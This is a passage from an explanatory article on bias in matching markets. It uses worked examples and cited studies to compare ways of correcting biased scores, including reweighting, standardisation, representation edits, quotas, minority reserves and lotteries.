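For each position, pymetrics trained a model using at least 50 of the employer's current staff as examples of success and random people from the pymetrics database for comparison. The employer chose which staff to include. If earlier hiring had favoured one group, the examples could reflect that, even though the games included no questions about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model.

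The six applicants show how such a loop can preserve an error. Suppose they look for work again, and the employers replace the faulty model with one that estimates ability from the job each person last held. In an unbiased market, b1 to b6 would employ people with scores of 90, 88, 80, 78, 70 and 68, so the new model gives those scores to the people who last held those jobs. X80 worked for b2 and gets 88, while Y88 worked for b3 and gets 80. X70 gets 78, and Y78 gets 70. The order is the same as before, so all six get their old jobs back, even though the new model doesn't multiply Y's scores by 0.85.

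If the cause of the original error remains, the gap widens. Multiplying Y's new values by 0.85 gives 68, 59.5 and 57.8, while X's values are 90, 88 and 78. X70 now overtakes Y88, and all three members of X have better jobs than anyone in Y. The model applied the same bias in both rounds, but in the second round the data already contained the results of the first.

A dating site can create a similar loop without any hiring records. Mehrabi and colleagues point out that users can click only on what a site shows them. If the site rarely shows members of some group, those members get few clicks, and a model trained on clicks will predict that they are unpopular.

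Performance records are better training data than past decisions, because they can show that a prediction was wrong. If b3 measures Y88's performance, it will find a score of 88 where the model predicted 74.8. But employers can measure only the people they hire. When there are just four jobs, Y78 never gets one, so no employer has a record showing that Y78 would have done better than X70.

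## Can biased inputs be corrected before, during or after matching?

The most direct remedy is to correct the scores before matching. In the six-applicant example, the model multiplies group Y's scores by 0.85, so dividing them by 0.85 restores the true order and the right matching. This requires knowing who belongs to Y and how large the discount is.

### Correcting the data or the scores

Reweighting the training data, which seems to avoid both requirements at the time of scoring, helps only if the model has some input that lets it treat the two groups' scores differently. Counting each record from the smaller group more heavily has the same effect as collecting more data on that group. In the language-test example, this changes the predictions but not the order of the applicants, so the matching stays the same.

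Fitting a separate calibration line to each group works better because it removes the error. The company then needs to know each applicant's group and have performance records from both groups, but employers have these records only for people they hired.

Standardisation needs no performance records, but it assumes that the groups are equally able. It rescales each group's scores to the same average and spread. In the six-applicant example, the predicted scores are 90, 80 and 70 for X and 74.8, 66.3 and 57.8 for Y. Both sets are evenly spaced, so rescaling makes them identical, and each member of X ties with a member of Y. The true scores in each tied pair differ by two points, so standardisation removes a small real difference along with the bias.

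A designer who estimates the discount directly can also misjudge it. With six applicants, any estimate from about 0.832 to 0.934 restores the right matching. If the estimate is 0.75, Y88's corrected score is 99.7, and all three members of X end up one job too low.

The margin is much smaller in a large market with few places. In Kumar and Vishnoi's model, suppose the true multiplier is 0.85 and each institution has places for a fifth of one group. Their formula for the first institution's cutoff gives these results:

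| Designer's estimate of the multiplier | Advantaged candidates admitted | Disadvantaged candidates admitted |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 17.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.90 | 12.6% | 7.4% |
| 0.85 (correct) | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.80 | 7.3% | 12.7% |

An error of 0.05 in either direction makes one group about 1.7 times as likely as the other to get in, which is still far better than no correction.

Celis, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Centralized Selection with Preferences in the Presence of Biases*, doubt that designers can estimate the discount reliably. Data from past rounds of admissions may be enough, but data from a single round isn't. An openly prejudiced interviewer can also defeat the correction by giving one group disproportionately low scores.

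Even when the size of a bonus is known, someone must decide who should get it. China has awarded bonus points in high-school admissions to selected students from underperforming middle schools. In *Who gets the bonus?*, Dur, Kesten and colleagues found significant flaws in how officials distributed these points. They propose a rule that determines the recipients during selection, and prove that under this rule deferred acceptance remains stable and students can still safely report their true preferences.

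If the bias can't be removed, a designer may be able to make the institutions' evaluations agree more. Kumar and Vishnoi calculate which combinations of less bias and more agreement reach a given level of representation. But in the market above, even identical evaluations leave the disadvantaged group only about half as likely to get a place, so any further improvement has to come from reducing the bias.

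### Editing a trained model

Retraining a large model every time the rules change is expensive. Singh and Prasad (2026), in *When Is a Cheap Fairness Edit Safe?*, study a quick edit to a model that is already in use. Such a model has an encoder, which turns each applicant and each employer into a list of numbers called a representation, and a scorer, which turns a pair of representations into a score. The edit sits between the two and changes only the applicants' representations:

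1. Rescale the representations so that they vary equally in every direction. This is called whitening.
2. Subtract one group's average representation from the other's to find the direction in which the groups differ, u.
3. Reduce each applicant's component in that direction by a fraction γ.
4. Undo the rescaling, so that the scorer receives numbers of the kind it was trained on.

If W is the whitening step and u has length 1, an applicant's representation x becomes

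W⁻¹(I − γuuᵀ)Wx.

Setting γ to 0 changes nothing, and setting it to 1 removes the direction completely. For example, if the groups' averages differ only in the first rescaled number, setting γ to 0.5 halves that number for every applicant.

The program needs group labels to find the direction, but it then applies the same formula to everyone, so it doesn't need to know a new applicant's group. With few labels, the direction is inaccurate. In Singh and Prasad's tests, it was off by roughly 37 degrees with labels for 10 percent of applicants and 63 degrees with labels for 1 percent. With 1,000 people on each side, the edit took about 2 milliseconds, compared with 531 for deferred acceptance.

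Editing the scores is risky because deferred acceptance can turn a small change in them into a large change in the matching. In the previous section, one wrong score put five of six applicants in the wrong job. A small edit that reverses the order of two applicants can start the same kind of chain.

Singh and Prasad get a guarantee by assuming that, both before and after the edit, all employers rank applicants by the same quantity, called appeal, and all applicants rank employers by the same measure of quality. The only stable matching then pairs the best applicant with the best employer, the second best with the second best, and so on. If the edit shifts nobody's appeal by more than δ, it can reverse two applicants only if their appeals were within 2δ of each other. Each applicant can therefore move past only those with similar appeal, and their new employer is close in rank to the old one.

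Welfare, meaning the average true value of the matched pairs, therefore changes by at most a constant times the shift in appeal, plus an allowance for a few applicants with larger shifts and a term that shrinks as the market grows. The constant is larger when many applicants have similar appeal, when employers' quality falls steeply from one rank to the next, and when a pair's value depends heavily on the employer's quality.

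The bound is far too loose to be useful. In 30 simulated markets that met the assumption exactly and had strong bias, welfare changed by 0.066 on average, while the bound averaged about 260,000. A second bound, which uses the average drop in employer quality instead of the steepest and has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, averaged 0.87 in the same markets. It was smaller than the difference in welfare between the best and worst possible matchings in 69 percent of the tests, but that is a low standard.

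### A screen for deciding whether to use the edit

Before deployment, Singh and Prasad screen the edit at several strengths. The screen first counts the pairs of applicants that employers do not all rank in the same order. If these make up more than 55 percent of all pairs at any strength, the screen returns OUT-OF-SCOPE.

Otherwise it runs the matching at each strength. It returns PASS if some strength meets two targets, and KILL if none does:

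- The edit closes at least 40 percent of the gap between the groups in the average quality of their employers.
- The matching keeps at least 90 percent of its welfare advantage over a random matching.

The theorem holds only when there is no disagreement at all, so a market can pass the screen even if the bound doesn't apply to it. The decision then depends on the trial matchings, which require an estimate of each pair's true value. If that estimate has the same bias as the scores, the screen will mismeasure the loss caused by the edit.

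On 30 synthetic markets held out for testing, the screen gave the expected verdict every time. It passed the ten with strong bias and little connection between group and merit, rejected the ten with the opposite pattern, and marked the ten without a shared ranking as out of scope. Because only 20 of these markets should not have passed, the true rate of false passes could still be as high as 16 percent. The test markets were also clear-cut cases. On 125 calibration markets that included intermediate cases, the best welfare threshold had a balanced accuracy of 84 percent, which is the average of its success rates on markets that should pass and markets that shouldn't.

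Singh and Prasad then used data on law-school applicants, candidates in Brazil's national exam and participants in a speed-dating experiment. In the first two markets, the applicants' records were real but the schools were simulated. They compared three encoders, running 30 trials of each per market. Matrix factorization summarises a table of interactions by its main patterns, a two-tower network processes each side separately, and a graph network passes information between linked applicants and employers.

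| Market | Factorization: in scope | Factorization: PASS | Two-tower and graph networks: in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Brazilian exam | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| Speed dating | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The neural networks therefore failed the screen in every trial, and no trial met the theorem's exact assumption. In the law-school and exam markets, the networks were trained on data in which every school valued the applicants in the same order, apart from random noise. Even so, for almost every pair of applicants, the networks' scores ordered the two differently for at least one school than for the others.

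A PASS also doesn't mean that the edit has removed group membership from the representations. In 15 markets that passed, a simple linear classifier could still separate the groups perfectly using the edited representations. The screen often selects a partial edit, which shrinks the difference between groups but leaves it detectable. The edit makes the matching depend less on the attribute, but another program could still use the same representations to discriminate.

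In the comparison, standardising the scores by group was more effective than the edit. In markets where the gap came mostly from bias, standardisation closed 97 percent of it and the edit closed 61 percent, and welfare rose slightly under both. The two methods were not applied at equal strength, because the edit stops once it meets the targets. However, standardisation requires knowing every applicant's group and comes with no warning about when to avoid it.

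### Quotas and reserved places

A matching rule can also limit the groups' shares directly, commonly through a majority quota, which caps the number of majority students a school may admit. Kojima (2012), in *School choice*, proved that in some markets such a quota hurts every minority student, whichever stable rule the designer uses.

In an example market with three students, x1 and x2 belong to the majority and y1 belongs to the minority. School b1 has two places and school b2 has one, and both rank x1 first, x2 second and y1 third.

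| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | b1 | b2 |
| x2 | b1 | b2 |
| y1 | b2 | b1 |

Without a quota, everyone gets their first choice. If b1 may admit only one majority student, it turns x2 away. x2 then applies to b2 and displaces y1, the only minority student, who has to go to b1. This is the only stable matching under the quota, and it leaves y1 worse off.

Hafalir, Yenmez and Yildirim (2013), in *Effective affirmative action in school choice*, found that this kind of harm is common in simulations. In some cases, rigid quotas left 25 percent of minority students and 55 percent of majority students worse off. Choosing the quota carefully doesn't solve the problem, because small errors in predicting where minority students will apply can spread through the market. Courts or school districts often set the quotas, so a school with empty places may be unable to relax its quota.

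Their alternative is a minority reserve. A school prefers any minority student to any majority student until it has filled its reserved places, but majority students can take those places if no minority student wants them. If b1 reserves one place in the example, x2 takes it because y1 doesn't apply for it, and everyone gets their first choice again. Hafalir and colleagues proved that for every stable matching under majority quotas, there is one under the corresponding reserves that is at least as good for every student. When students propose, reserves also can't leave every minority student worse off than with no policy.

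*On the Equivalence of Two Competing Affirmative Actions in School Choice* (Liu, 2021) shows that the two policies produce the same matching if the market is competitive enough or has enough schools. *Affirmative action through minority reserves*, a laboratory experiment, found that reserves improved stability but had disappointing effects on efficiency.

These policies aim at diversity, but reserving places for each group can also correct biased scores. Celis and colleagues divide each institution's places between the groups in proportion to their numbers, then match each group separately. If the bias multiplies every score in a group by the same number, it doesn't change the order within the group, so the designer doesn't need to know how large the bias is.

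Suppose the six applicants face three employers with two vacancies each.

| Employer | True scores | Predicted scores | Predicted scores, one place per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | X90, Y88 | X90, X80 | X90, Y88 |
| b2 | X80, Y78 | Y88, X70 | X80, Y78 |
| b3 | X70, Y68 | Y78, Y68 | X70, Y68 |

The last column would be the same if the model multiplied Y's scores by 0.5. Guaranteeing Y half of the jobs would change nothing here, because Y already has half of them and the unfairness is in who gets the better jobs.

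Celis and colleagues prove that in large markets their method gives both groups nearly equal chances of getting their first choice and selects candidates whose total ability is nearly the highest possible. They tested it on the scores of 384,977 students who took the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology in 2009, with simulated preferences over the 33 most selective programmes. They calculated the proportion of each group that got their first choice, then divided the smaller proportion by the larger. This ratio was at least 0.9 when each group had separate places at each programme, and at most 0.5 when each group had only an overall share of places.

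The method assumes that true ability and preferences have the same distribution in both groups. The assumption about ability can't be checked from the exam data, which contains only the scores. The guarantee also requires all institutions to rank candidates by one common score. And the corrected matching looks unstable to anyone who trusts the predictions. In the table, X80 would rather work for b1, which sees a score of 80 for X80 and only 74.8 for Y88. If X80 and b1 can make a private arrangement, they may undo the correction.

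Group shares may also be unlawful. In 2023, the US Supreme Court held that race-conscious admissions at two universities violated the Equal Protection Clause.

Repairing a finished matching is harder. It requires knowing that Y88 belongs above X80, which is the same information needed to correct the scores, and moving one person displaces another. None of these studies tests such a repair.

### When nobody knows who is better

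A model's ranking may also be uncertain. Suppose a1 and a2 both want job b1, and the model estimates a 60 percent chance that a1 is the better candidate. If the matching algorithm ranks candidates by expected merit, a1 gets the job every time.

In *Fairness in Matching under Uncertainty*, Devic, Kempe and colleagues (2023) argue that people shouldn't lose out because of the program's uncertainty. They require that, for every k, each person is at least as likely to get one of their top k choices as they would be if everyone's true merit were revealed before the matching. In the example, a1 must get b1 60 percent of the time and a2 must get it 40 percent. One way to meet this requirement is to draw a possible set of merits at random from the model's estimates and run deferred acceptance on it, with the applicants proposing. Devic and colleagues also use an optimisation method to find the lottery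 that meets the requirement with the highest value for the organiser.

The optimisation estimates those chances by simulating many matchings. If someone deserves their first choice only in rare cases, the simulation may miss those cases, and the optimisation could then give that person no chance of getting it. The method therefore guarantees everyone a small chance of each choice. For 200 people a side, the paper's worst-case formulas require roughly 100 million simulated matchings to keep 90 percent of the promised fairness.

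The lottery reduces the harm from a biased model but doesn't remove it. If a1 and a2 are in fact equally likely to be better, a2 should get b1 half the time. With the biased estimate, the lottery gives a2 a 40 percent chance, compared with none under sorting.

### Does the correction help or harm the other side?

If the bias is a mistake, employers as a group gain from correcting it, but not by much. Celis and colleagues analyse two equally large groups whose ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with places for half of all candidates. If the evaluation multiplies one group's scores by β, the institutions select candidates whose total ability is a fraction

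2/3 + 4β / (3(1 + β)²)

of the best possible. When β is 0.5, members of the disadvantaged group are half as likely to get a place, but the institutions lose less than 4 percent. They may therefore have little reason to look for the bias. Some employers also lose from the correction, as b3 and b5 do in the original six-applicant example.

In Singh and Prasad's simulations, standardising the scores lowered welfare by about 3 percent when the gap between groups reflected merit. Singh and Prasad measure the value of each pair as a whole, so their results don't show which side bore the loss. Hafalir and colleagues compare the policies by how students fare and don't measure the effect on schools.

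If an employer's ranking reflects prejudice, any correction makes the employer worse off by its own standards. Karni and colleagues point out that if everyone's favourite hospital discriminates, every stable matching may be blatantly unfair. They therefore weaken the requirement of stability so that a hospital can object to a fair matching only if it prefers another fair one.

Correcting the scores can also reveal a conflict between the sides that the bias had hidden. Suppose a1 prefers b1 and a2 prefers b2. On accurate scores, b1 prefers a2 and b2 prefers a1, which is the smallest conflict described earlier. If a model scores a2 too low, so that both employers prefer a1, the only stable matching is a1–b1 and a2–b2, which gives both applicants their first choice.

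Correcting a2's score adds a second stable matching, in which both employers get their first choice and both applicants get their last. If the applicants propose, the resulting match stays the same. If the employers propose, the correction moves a2 from their first-choice employer to their last. In other markets, the correction instead removes a conflict between the two sides that the error had created.

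Devic and colleagues deliberately favor applicants by measuring fairness against the stable matching that is best for them. If all merits are known in Example 1, their full requirement gives everyone in A their first choice and everyone in B their last. They note that a designer could choose a different stable matching as the standard.

These studies provide no direct evidence of how often a correction widens or narrows the gap between the sides. Celis and colleagues assume that all institutions rank candidates alike, and Singh and Prasad assume that all applicants rank employers alike, even in the speed-dating market. Under either assumption there is only one stable matching, so the result is the same whichever side proposes.
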